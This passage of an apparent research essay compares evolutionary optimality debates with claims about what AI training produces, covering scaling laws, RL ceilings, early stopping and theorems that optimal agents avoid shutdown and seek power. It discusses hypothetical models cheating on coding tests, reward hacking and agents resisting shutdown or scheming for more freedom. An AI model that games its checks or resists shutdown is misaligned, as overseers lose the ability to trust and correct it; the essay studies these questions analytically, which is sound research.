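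Another difficulty, raised by Brandon and Rausher, is that how much selection explains can depend on when the analysis starts. Zhang (2022), in *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, illustrates this with a population that has three variants of a trait. The best variant is rare, and drift eliminates it. Selection then spreads the second best through the whole population. Selection completely explains the outcome if the analysis starts after the loss, but an analysis that starts earlier will show that drift determined which variant won. Brandon and Rausher proposed starting when all the relevant variants exist.

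Claims about training also need to specify a starting point. Suppose fine-tuning on worked examples makes a model stop producing the behavior that would have earned the most reward, and RL then strengthens the best of the remaining behaviors. The result would be optimal among the behaviors the model still produced when RL began, but not among those it produced before fine-tuning.

Orzack and Sober hoped that 40 or 50 properly designed studies could show whether most traits are optimal, perhaps within ten years. Zhang notes that nobody had done this by 2022, and doubts that anyone could, partly because the studies would cover very different lengths of time. A test of a bacterium's new ability to feed on citrate might cover less than two decades, and a test of the coelacanth's deep-sea vision about 200 million years, yet each would count as one result. There is also no complete list of traits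 from which to draw a fair sample, and biologists who look for good design will tend to find more of it.

The sampling problem seems at least as bad for AI. Researchers look for reward hacking mainly in tasks where they expect it, so the share of published experiments that find it is weak evidence of how often optimality-based predictions succeed in general. The time problem is milder, since developers can record when a training run started and save copies of the model along the way.

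### The phenotypic gambit

An optimality model of bee foraging leaves out genetics. The modeler compares behaviors as if offspring copied a parent's behavior and mutation had produced every behavior being compared. Alan Grafen named this the phenotypic gambit in 1984, a phenotype being an organism's observable traits. Biologists who use it are betting that the real genetics, which they usually don't know, would not change the model's predictions much.

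Sickle-cell disease is the standard case in which the bet fails. People inherit two copies of a hemoglobin gene, one from each parent. Where malaria is common, those with two normal copies are vulnerable to it. Those with one normal and one sickle copy, called heterozygotes, have some protection. Two sickle copies cause a severe disease. Let the fitnesses of these three types be 1 − s, 1 and 1 − t, and let q be the proportion of sickle copies among all copies of the gene. If people mate at random, a copy's partner is a sickle copy with probability q, so the average fitness for each kind of copy is:

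normal copies: (1 − q)(1 − s) + q = 1 − s(1 − q)

sickle copies: (1 − q) + q(1 − t) = 1 − tq

Sickle copies spread when their average fitness is higher than that of normal copies and decline when it is lower. Their frequency, q, settles where the two averages are equal, which is when tq = s(1 − q), or q = s/(s + t).

With s = 0.1 and t = 0.9, q settles at 0.1. At conception, 81% of the population then has two normal copies, 18% has one of each and 1% has two sickle copies. Mean fitness is 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.91. A modeler relying on the gambit would predict that everyone has the best type, one copy of each, giving a mean fitness of 1. That population cannot last, because a quarter of its children would have two normal copies and another quarter two sickle copies, so the children's mean fitness would be 0.75.

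Selection has still maximized mean fitness, which is higher at q = 0.1 than at any other value of q under random mating. But inheritance limits the possible mixtures of genotypes, and even in the best one, 82% of people do not have the best combination of genes. In Orzack and Sober's terms, selection is important but not sufficient.

This obstacle has no direct counterpart in AI training, because gradient descent does not shuffle genes. But arguments about what training favors usually make an assumption like the gambit's, that training can adjust each of a model's behaviors separately. Take the coding model from the first section, whose cheats pass 90% of the time, and suppose that 80% of its tasks are solvable and that honest attempts at those pass 95% of the time. The best policy is to work honestly on the solvable tasks and cheat on the rest, which passes 94% of the time overall. But if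 the network cannot distinguish the two kinds of task, the best policy it can carry out is to cheat on everything, which passes 90% of the time, compared with 76% for always working honestly. If we forecast from the unrestricted optimum, we would expect the model to cheat on only a fifth of the tasks.

### Whether selection maximizes fitness

Sickle-cell disease involves a single gene, and in that case selection at least pushes mean fitness upward. With two or more genes, mean fitness can fall. P. A. P. Moran showed in 1964 that interactions between genes can keep a population from maximizing its mean fitness. Suppose organisms carry one copy of each gene, the combinations AB and ab have a fitness of 1, and the mismatched combinations Ab and aB have a fitness of 0.8. A population that is half AB and half ab has a mean fitness of 1. If its members mate at random and the two genes are inherited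 independently, a quarter of the offspring are mismatched, and mean fitness falls to 0.95 in one generation. In this example one matched pair would eventually take over and fitness would recover, but other arrangements of genes can hold a population below its maximum indefinitely.

Defenders of optimality models reply that such obstacles are temporary. Parker and Maynard Smith argued that mutation supplies new variants that remove the obstacles, and Peter Hammerstein illustrated this idea in 1996 with his "streetcar theory" of evolution. A population that genetics holds short of the optimum is like a streetcar at a stop. A new mutation is like a passenger getting on, after which the streetcar may move again. The population reaches the final stop only when no possible mutation could do better, and its traits then match the predictions of an optimality model or its game-theoretic equivalent.

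In the sickle-cell example, the passenger could be a mutation that puts a normal and a sickle copy side by side on the same chromosome, so that they are inherited together. If one of each is enough for full fitness, whatever the other chromosome contains, people with the new chromosome have a fitness of 1, about 10% above the population average of 0.91. The new chromosome could spread to everyone, and the best type would then breed true.

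The mutation might also never appear. Godfrey-Smith, following Sober, stresses that a selective advantage, however large, does not make a mutation more likely to arise. If it did arise, drift could still eliminate it. Gould and Lewontin cite a rule of thumb that a new mutation survives with a probability of about twice its advantage, so this one would have a little under a one in five chance. Zhang makes a similar point about genes with one good effect and one bad one. Richard Dawkins had argued that selection could favor other genes that separate the two effects, but that possibility does not show that the effects are separate now, or when they will be.

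The mathematicians Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman put the distinction more formally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, short-term evolution works on a fixed set of genotypes, which often doesn't include the optimum. Long-term evolution is a series of such episodes, with new variants arriving between them. It can reach the optimum if the right mutations occur and the environment stays stable for long enough. An RL run lies somewhere between the two, because a model can produce behaviors that nobody showed it, but developers choose when the run ends.

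A further condition, which applies however many mutations are available, is that the best trait remains the best as the population changes. Gould and Lewontin repeat an example of Lewontin's in which a mutation doubles the number of eggs that an animal lays. Selection favors the mutation at every step, so it spreads quickly. But if food is limited, the extra young starve, and once every animal has the mutation, each leaves no more surviving offspring than before. The population may even shrink if the extra young attract predators.

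Metz (2008) worked out exactly when selection simply maximizes a population's growth rate. Write r(X, E) for the growth rate of a trait X in an environment E, where the environment includes the effects of the population itself. Selection maximizes r only if, for some fixed reference environment E₀,

r(X, E) = α(r(X, E₀), E), with α increasing in its first argument.

In words, changing the environment may raise or lower every trait's growth rate but must never change how the traits rank by growth rate. Metz concludes that pure optimization works only when the feedback between a population and its environment is "of a particularly simple kind." The philosopher Jonathan Birch reviewed the wider search for a law of fitness maximization and similarly suggested giving up on a universal law and looking for principles that hold under stated conditions. Biologists could then check whether those conditions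 hold for particular traits.

RL with a fixed grader meets a condition like Metz's, because the reward for an answer does not depend on how often the model gives it. Subtracting a group's average reward changes the size of an update but not how the attempts rank. The condition fails when models train against each other, or when developers keep revising the grader in response to what the model does. If they add a check for whichever cheat has become most common, the cheat that gets the most reward is one that is still rare, and the policy that was optimal before the check may now get no reward.

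## Predictions that need an exact optimum and predictions that need less

Orzack and Sober separated the claim that selection was an important cause of a trait from the claim that it made the trait optimal. Claims about what training produces also differ in how much they assume. They come in three grades:

1. Exact-optimum claims: the system has X because the optimum has X.
2. Regret-bound claims: every system within a stated regret of the optimum has X. Regret is the gap between the score a system gets and the best score possible.
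3. Trend claims: training raises the share of the system's behavior that shows X.

Suppose a coding model can either submit an answer at once or check it first. It passes 92% of tasks when it checks and 90% when it doesn't. The optimal policy always checks, so if training reaches the exact optimum, the model will check its answers. But a model that never checks scores only 2 percentage points lower, so we can't predict whether a model checks if we know only that it scores within 2 points of the optimum.

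A tighter bound does imply something. A model that checks a fraction c of its answers has a regret of at least 2 × (1 − c) points, so if its regret is at most r points, then

c ≥ 1 − r/2.

A model with a regret of half a point must check at least 75% of its answers, while one with a regret of one point might check only half. In general, a regret bound guarantees that a system has some of the trait only if the bound is smaller than the loss from lacking the trait entirely.

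Trend claims can hold even when a model is very far from the optimum. If training raises the rate of checking from one answer in 1,000 to one in 100, the rate has increased tenfold, but the model still almost never checks. Most measurements of behavior during RL support trend claims, but people sometimes cite them as evidence for the other kinds.

### Why optimal policies tend to seek power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known result about AI that assumes exactly optimal agents. Its theorems show that, for such agents, a tendency to seek power can follow from the structure of the environment alone. Before this, some researchers had argued that highly intelligent agents would seek power whatever their goals, and others had replied that this was just projecting human instincts onto machines.

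The setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states. Each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each possible next state, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy collects the most reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, roughly, as the reward that optimal policies could collect from there, averaged over many reward functions. A state with many options has a lot of power because an agent there could do well at many goals, while an agent that has been shut down has no options left.

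*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates its central argument with a simplified game of Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and finish with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is best in two of the six possible orders, and one of the fruits is best in the other four. Whenever death is best, swapping its reward with either fruit's makes survival best. Survival is best more often because it includes more outcomes, and the particular numbers don't matter.

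In the theorems, "most reward functions" refers to a count over all the versions of a reward function made by reassigning its numbers to the states. If the environment has the right symmetry, then for any starting reward function, at least as many versions favor the action that keeps more options open as favor the alternative. For agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time, it follows that most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown when the agent could remain in any of several other states.

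Votes of this kind are not probabilities, because most reassignments of Pac-Man's rewards look nothing like the game's real scoring and developers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but suggest that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the symmetry argument doesn't show that such rewards are hard to find.

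Optimal agents also don't always go where they would have the most power. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which the action leading to more power is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour. A later paper, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), argues that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, so knowing that power is useful doesn't help predict what the agent will do. It argues that predictions are likely to be better for agents with a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power.

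These theorems all concern optimal policies. They support premise 1, that power-seeking scores higher than its rivals, for most reward functions. They don't establish whether training can find the power-seeking policy or whether it runs long enough to do so.

An appendix to the same paper shows how much this can matter. An agent first goes left or right. On the left, half of the available actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, there are three final states and ten to the power of ten billion actions. One action leads to the first state, one to the second, and all the others to the third. If the final states have random rewards between 0 and 1, an optimal agent can expect 2/3 on the left, the average for the best of two, and 3/4 on the right, the average for the best of three. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will soon find both final states on the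 left but almost certainly only one on the right, where it can expect just 1/2. The agent that training would produce therefore has less power on the right than on the left, the reverse of what holds for an optimal agent.

Turner and colleagues pointed out that learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expected their main conclusions to generalize. In two later papers, researchers tried to show that these conclusions do generalize.

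### Retargetable agents

Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a property they call retargetability. Here, a decision procedure takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from death to survival if rearranging the setting in some fixed way turns every choice of death into a choice of survival. Suppose n rearrangements do this and no two ever produce the same new setting. Then every setting that leads to death has n partners that lead to survival, so at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

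Retargetability requires little of the agent. Even an agent that always picks the outcome with the lowest reward is retargetable, because swapping two rewards changes its choice. A rule that takes a setting from 1 to 6 and chooses death only when the setting is 1 is also retargetable, but a rule that chooses death at every setting is not.

For a training process, the setting is the reward function and the choice is what the trained policy does. Turner and Tadepalli consider *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player has to leave the first room to find most of the treasure. DQN, an influential RL algorithm from 2015, fails the condition because it explores too little to learn to leave that room under any reward function of the kind they consider. Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for hard exploration problems, probably meets the condition.

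So predictions based on retargetability don't require an optimal agent, but they still require premise 3, that the behavior is within reach. Researchers could easily run the same test on the six models in Khalifa and colleagues' first experiment that kept doing arithmetic when they could have cheated. They could reward only cheating and see whether RL then produced it.

Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, since a method is useful largely because people can direct it at different tasks. This is plausible, and the same RL methods do train models for different kinds of work. But the prediction about power requires that training can be retargeted between accepting and resisting shutdown, and being able to retarget it between writing code and solving equations doesn't establish that. The paper also suggests that different rewards would give an advanced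 agent different internal goals, but labels this as speculation. Its conclusion is also about most settings, whereas developers choose their settings with care.

### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, start with an agent that has learned a goal, which may differ from the reward its developers used. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. They then assume that the agent's goal is drawn at random from this set, and consider an unfamiliar situation where the agent can either shut down or carry on.

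The training data do not constrain how much the agent values states it never visited, so rearranging those values gives another goal that fits the data. Shutdown gives its reward only once, whereas the agent could return to certain other states again and again. For example, if a reward one step later counts for 90% as much, an agent that can stay in a state from the next step onward collects up to ten times that state's reward. A goal can therefore make shutdown the best choice only if it gives shutdown a higher reward than any such state. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of one of these states then makes avoiding shutdown the best choice. If the agent can revisit n states often enough, avoiding shutdown is the best choice under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, which is half of them for one such state and 90% for nine.

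Krakovna and Kramar make simplifying assumptions, including that rewards are never negative. If rewards could be negative, returning to a bad state many times would be worse than shutting down once. The agent must also be unable to get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training.

The theorem no longer requires the agent to want the training reward, but it still requires the agent to behave exactly optimally in training and to pursue its learned goal exactly optimally afterward. It therefore doesn't cover a model that missed a way to cheat that training would have rewarded, as many do. The assumption that the learned goal is drawn at random is at least as doubtful, because training has inductive biases, and a strong enough bias toward goals that permit shutdown would reverse the result.

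Neither paper gives a regret bound for power-seeking. Proving one would require showing that every policy that accepts shutdown loses more than some stated amount of reward. The size of that loss depends on the actual rewards, which the symmetry argument was designed not to depend on. If avoiding shutdown is better by only 0.001, an agent with a regret of 0.001 can accept shutdown every time.

### Causal models from regret bounds

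Regret-bound claims do exist for a different trait, having a model of the world. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent that observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a utility, or score. The environment consists of variables that cause one another, such as diseases and symptoms. A shift changes some of these variables from outside, as when a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have already had a certain treatment. The agent knows what has changed but cannot practice under the new conditions. Its regret must be at most δ after every such shift:

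expected utility of the agent ≥ expected utility of the best policy − δ.

Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments of this kind, one can then work out an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. The model is exact at zero regret, and for small regrets the error in its probabilities grows in proportion to δ.

The proof works by finding the point where the agent switches from one action to another. Suppose a doctor must use one policy for patients from two wards. Waiting is better than treating by a known 0.5 units of utility in ward A, while treating is better by an unknown amount in ward B. As the share of patients from ward B rises, an optimal doctor switches from waiting to treating exactly when the two effects balance. If the switch comes at 50%, the unknown benefit must also be 0.5. But a doctor with a regret of up to 0.05 could switch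 anywhere between 45% and 55%, so the estimated benefit could be anything from about 0.41 to 0.61. Repeating this under many shifts recovers the probabilities that connect the variables.

As the regret grows, the weakest causal links disappear first, because the error exceeds their effects. The theorem also requires the agent to do well after shifts to any of the environment's variables, including ones it can't observe. It covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, so it would apply to a diagnosis but not to a course of treatment that changed the patient's later symptoms. Richens and Everitt expect this last restriction could be removed.

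### World models in agents with long-term goals

A year later, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar theorem for agents whose actions do change the environment. In this case the environment stays the same and the goals vary. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. Cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, and then returning to the charger has a depth of 3. The regret bound is now a proportion. For every goal of depth n or less,

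agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success.

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. From the agent's choices alone, one can calculate an estimate of P whose error satisfies

error ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The method in effect offers the agent a series of bets. For example, suppose a robot will push a sticky door 50 times, and its first move commits it to one of two goals: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. A good agent picks "more than k" when k is low and "at most k" when k is high. If it switches at around 15, the door probably opens on about 15 of the 50 pushes, so P is about 0.3. A goal with 50 pushes has a depth of 101, because each push involves two sub-goals and the first move adds one.

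The guarantee becomes weaker as regret grows and as goals become shorter. The following table gives the largest possible error, according to the formula, when P is 0.5:

| Goal depth n | No regret (δ = 0) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.58 |
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

A guarantee of 0.5 or more is worthless, because guessing 0.5 for every probability is never off by more than that. At a depth of 3, then, the formula guarantees nothing useful even for an optimal agent. At a depth of 1,001, an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal one must still have a fairly accurate model. Its guarantee is the same as for an optimal agent at a depth of 101, because only the product (n − 1)(1 − δ) matters. An agent far from optimal must therefore still have the trait, provided that it keeps to the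 bound on very long tasks.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, an optimal agent at a depth of 101 could have an error of about 0.0045, more than four times P. An agent that assigns zero probability to a rare accident can therefore still satisfy the bound.

Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent must achieve its goals with its very next action, even a perfect agent's choices don't usefully narrow down how likely each action is to work. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, so it could pick the same one whether it works 40% or 90% of the time, as long as the alternatives are worse. Being optimal is therefore not always enough for this trait, and the range of tasks can matter more than how close the agent comes to the best score.

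Real agents will rarely satisfy the bound as stated, because it has to hold for every goal covered, although the proof uses a much smaller set of goals. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the formal guarantee empty. A simplified version of the method still recovered accurate models from agents whose average regret was low, and the average error shrank with goal depth at about the rate in the formula. This is encouraging, but it is an experimental result in one small type of environment, and the theorem does not cover it. For a language model, δ is often hard even to estimate, because the best possible score on a task is unclear.

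The theorem supports the word "contain" in the paper's title only in the sense that someone with access to the agent's choices could reconstruct the probabilities. It does not show that the agent uses them to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem just as a planner would. Conversely, an agent might know its environment well but plan so badly that it violates the bound, and the method could then miss what it knows.

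The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment, which a chatbot or a coding assistant cannot. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. Work on such theorems has continued in 2026. For example, *What Capable Agents Must Know* deals with decision-making under uncertainty, and Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and Alex Altair have analyzed world models in optimal reward maximizers. Judging by its title, their analysis is again about the exact optimum.

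### Motives with the same regret

Regret bounds are well suited to predicting that an agent has a world model, because an agent without one loses reward on long tasks. They can't distinguish the motives at issue in the dispute over scheming. Mallen's three families of motives tie for the top score, so an agent with zero regret could have any of them.

Krakovna and Kramar give a small-scale example of the problem from CoinRun, a video game. Researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end. As with Carlsmith's gold coins, reaching the coin and reaching the end fit the training equally well, so no one could have used a regret bound on the training levels to tell which goal the agent had learned.

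Adding levels with the coin in other places would help, because an agent that always ran to the end would then lose reward. Low regret on the larger set of levels would imply that the agent usually gets the coin, but it would not show whether the agent wants coins, wants the reward that comes with them, or collects them so that its developers will give it more freedom later. The world-model theorem has the same limitation, since it assumes that the goals people give the agent are known and measures how well the agent carries them out. Two agents that made the same choices for different reasons would yield the same world model.

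## How far from the optimum training stops

Applying a regret bound to a real model requires knowing how close its training came to the best possible score. Premise 4, that training lasts long enough for an advantage to take effect, raises the same question. Developers usually stop training when more of it no longer seems worth the cost, which can happen well short of the optimum.

### The loss that pretraining leaves

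The measurements are best for pretraining. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along smooth curves, which researchers call scaling laws. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. They worked out that the way to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computing was to train a very large model and stop "significantly short of convergence", the point at which further training hardly lowers the loss.

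How far short follows from their formula for the loss of a model with N parameters after S training steps:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

The N term is the loss the model would reach if training never ended, and the S term is the extra loss that further training would remove. The computation a run needs is proportional to N × S, so with a fixed amount of computation, a model twice as large gets half as many steps. The loss is lowest when the S term is 0.076/0.76, or one tenth, of the N term. The most efficient run therefore stops at a loss about 10% higher than the same model could eventually reach. Cutting that excess to 1% would take about 20 times as many steps, and the developer would get a lower loss by using that computation to train a larger model.

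Later work changed the recommended balance between size and training. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, Kaplan and colleagues had extrapolated from the early stages of many runs, which biased them toward models that were too large and trained too briefly. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a different formula to more than 400 models:

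loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here D is the number of tokens the model trains on. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even for an infinitely large model with endless training, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. A/N^α is the part due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the part due to its limited training. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate, and trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

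With their estimates (E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849), Chinchilla's reducible loss is

406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3392 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.2849 ≈ 0.085 + 0.142 ≈ 0.23 nats per token.

A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. (Rounding the two exponents to two decimal places gives 0.25 instead.) The geometric mean of the probabilities Chinchilla assigns to the right token would be about 15%, compared with 18% for a model at the floor.

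Only the 0.142 nats bears on premise 4. Chinchilla would still be 0.085 nats above the floor with the best possible parameter settings, because the network is too small. More training could gradually remove the 0.142 nats, but halving it would take about 11 times as much text.

Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the original paper and found that the published formula did not fit them well. Their own fit has a higher floor and different constants:

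loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

This reduces Chinchilla's distance from the floor to about 0.16 nats, and the part of it due to limited training to about 0.08 nats. The table also includes a smaller model with far more training because, according to the survey, developers now train small models well past the efficient point to make them cheap to run.

| Model | Fit | Due to limited size | Due to limited training | Total above the floor |
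|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Original | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Corrected | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | Original | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | Corrected | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

On the corrected fit, the small model is further from the floor than Chinchilla but much closer to its own optimum. So "near the optimum" can mean near the best that any model could do or near the best that this network could do. Predictions based on optimality require a trained network to be near the optimum in the second sense, and heavy training brings small models closer to it.

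These figures are rough because the fitted models had at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, so every row of the table involves extrapolation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the formula extrapolates by fitting it to runs that used less computing and predicting runs that used up to 50 times as much. The formula predicted poorly, and its errors grew as the gap in computing widened. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) rechecked the exponent that determines how fast model size should grow with computing. The estimate stayed near 0.5, which fits the advice to scale size and data together, but its confidence interval was more than forty times as wide as the published one. That advice is better supported than any particular value for the floor,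 which nobody can observe directly.

### A plateau that ended in 2026

Much more recently, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the loss of OpenAI's base models, which are models that have only been pretrained. The post calls the measure log-perplexity, which is the same average negative logarithm as the loss, as *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains. OpenAI measured 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

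Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed these figures for the evaluator METR. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. Nine months at the new rate would lower it by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old one. (These numbers are not comparable with Chinchilla's, because the test text and the way of dividing it into tokens are different.)

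Before this drop, the loss had hardly moved for a long time. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses even though they were almost three years apart. Later models had much lower losses, so pretraining had not reached its floor, though someone who saw only those earlier models could reasonably have concluded that it had.

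People disagree about why the loss started falling faster. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and computing at once. If so, the plateau came mostly from OpenAI's trouble with training rather than the limits of prediction. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artifact. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI's test sample was small and that the company may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Jared Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer at Anthropic, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with that company's own loss curve. Anthropic's loss also fell over time, but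 that doesn't establish that OpenAI's suddenly began falling faster.

OpenAI's record shows that the best loss the company achieved in 2025 was not close to the best achievable. It can't show how much further any single run would have gone, because it compares only finished models. Even OpenAI doesn't know how much lower loss could go. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists an "unknown floor" among the difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. Without knowing the floor, one can tell which of two models has the lower regret, but not how large either regret is.

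Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the effects of RL. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and that much of that gain came from RL.

### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

RL has scaling curves of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to measure how the share of problems that a model solves rises with the computing spent on RL. They fitted S-shaped curves:

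pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the amount needed for half of the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. Suppose R₀ is 30%, A is 60% and B is 1. The model reaches 45% at C_mid and 57% at nine times C_mid. Continuing to 99 times C_mid would add less than three percentage points, so a developer would probably stop long before that.

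A curve fitted to the early part of a run predicted the rest well, even in a run that lasted 100,000 processor-hours. Such a curve can be used during a run to estimate how close performance is to its ceiling, the level where it would stop improving. But the ceiling depends on the training method. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's final layer with greater numerical precision, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. The model and the problems were the same, so the model could have learned to do better than the first method's limit of 52%. Other choices, such as how to normalize the rewards, mostly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. Some methods that looked better early on had lower ceilings.

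So a flat reward curve is weak evidence for premise 4. It suggests that more of the same training will change little, but a behavior with a higher reward may still exist. The six models that kept doing arithmetic in Khalifa and colleagues' first experiment would have earned a reward on every question they got wrong if they had cheated. Their reward curves could have gone flat before the models reached the optimum.

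Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked at the parameters instead of the reward in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. For each matrix of parameters in a model, they subtracted the values before RL from the values after. They split each difference into components using singular value decomposition, which ranks the components by size. They then kept only the largest component of each difference, scaled it up to the size of the whole change and added it to the original model. On average, this recovered about 99% of the RL-trained model's reasoning performance.

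Cai and colleagues also found that the direction of that component at successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model) varied roughly linearly with the model's accuracy, with an average R² of 0.914, where 1 would be a perfect fit. They could extrapolate the final update from an early part of the run, which made training up to 2.5 times as fast while keeping more than 96% of the final performance. Neither regularity appeared when they used supervised fine-tuning or distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs.

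It is hard to tell from this whether such runs end at a plateau or while still moving. Near an optimum, the pushes from successive batches should mostly cancel, so steady movement in one direction suggests that the reward was still pushing the same way. But when Cai and colleagues tried different sizes for the main component, performance rose quickly and was highest at about 70% of the size of the full update. Moving further along the same line would probably not have helped these models much.

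The extrapolation also depends on the parameters continuing to move in the same direction late in the run. If a model discovered a way to cheat halfway through, its parameters might well start moving in a new direction, and an early forecast would miss the change. Cai and colleagues measured reasoning performance, so their results don't show whether rarer habits develop as smoothly.

### Stopping early on purpose

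Developers stop training early partly because of cost and partly because they know that the score they are optimizing is flawed. When a network trains for too long on few examples, it starts to memorize them, and its loss on new examples rises even as its loss on the training examples keeps falling. Early stopping means ending the run at about the point where the loss on new examples is lowest, deliberately short of the optimum for the training loss.

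A simplified case shows what this does to the network. Suppose each parameter has its own bowl-shaped loss, whose curvature measures how quickly the slope steepens away from the bottom. After k steps, gradient descent has moved a parameter this fraction of the way to its optimum:

1 − (1 − step size × curvature)^k

If step size times curvature is 0.01, a parameter covers 63% of the distance to its best value in 100 steps. If the product is 0.0001, it covers 1%. Early stopping therefore leaves the parameters that most affect the loss fairly close to their best values and the others almost where they began.

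This is why some researchers regard early stopping as a kind of prior that favors solutions near the starting point. That idea was central to a recent dispute. In 2025, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths reported that they had distilled a Bayesian learner's prior for simple rules into a neural network. They trained the network on thousands of artificial languages, each a set of strings generated by some rule, and it then learned new languages from only a few examples. Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, noted that training on each new language lasted only 6 to 15 epochs, or passes through the examples.

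Well and colleagues continued training for 55 epochs on each of 56 languages and tested the network on a million strings per language. Training loss kept falling while test performance got worse. The effect was clearest in languages where few of the test strings had appeared in training, and changing the optimizer's schedule made little difference. A Bayesian learner with the right prior would normally settle on the correct rule however long it trained. Well and colleagues conclude that the network succeeded because it had a good starting point and very little training.

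They also consider whether the short training could have supplied the prior. In some simple settings it can, but McCoy and Griffiths's method doesn't determine how many epochs to use. The correct rule would have to be reachable in exactly the number of steps used, which would take unusual luck.

The lowest training loss was misleading for predicting what this network would do, because only a worse network, which the original experiment never produced, had that loss. A flawed reward can mislead in the same way. If developers stop an RL run when users start to complain about flattery, a forecast based on the reward would describe a more flattering model that they decided not to train. The forecast could still be a useful warning to developers who plan a longer run.

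### Adaptation in bacteria and in the wild

Biologists can watch a population approach an optimum over many more generations than most studies cover. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from nearly identical ancestors, and he has kept them in the same simple environment, with fresh sugar each day. His laboratory periodically freezes samples so it can revive ancestors and measure fitness by having them compete against their descendants.

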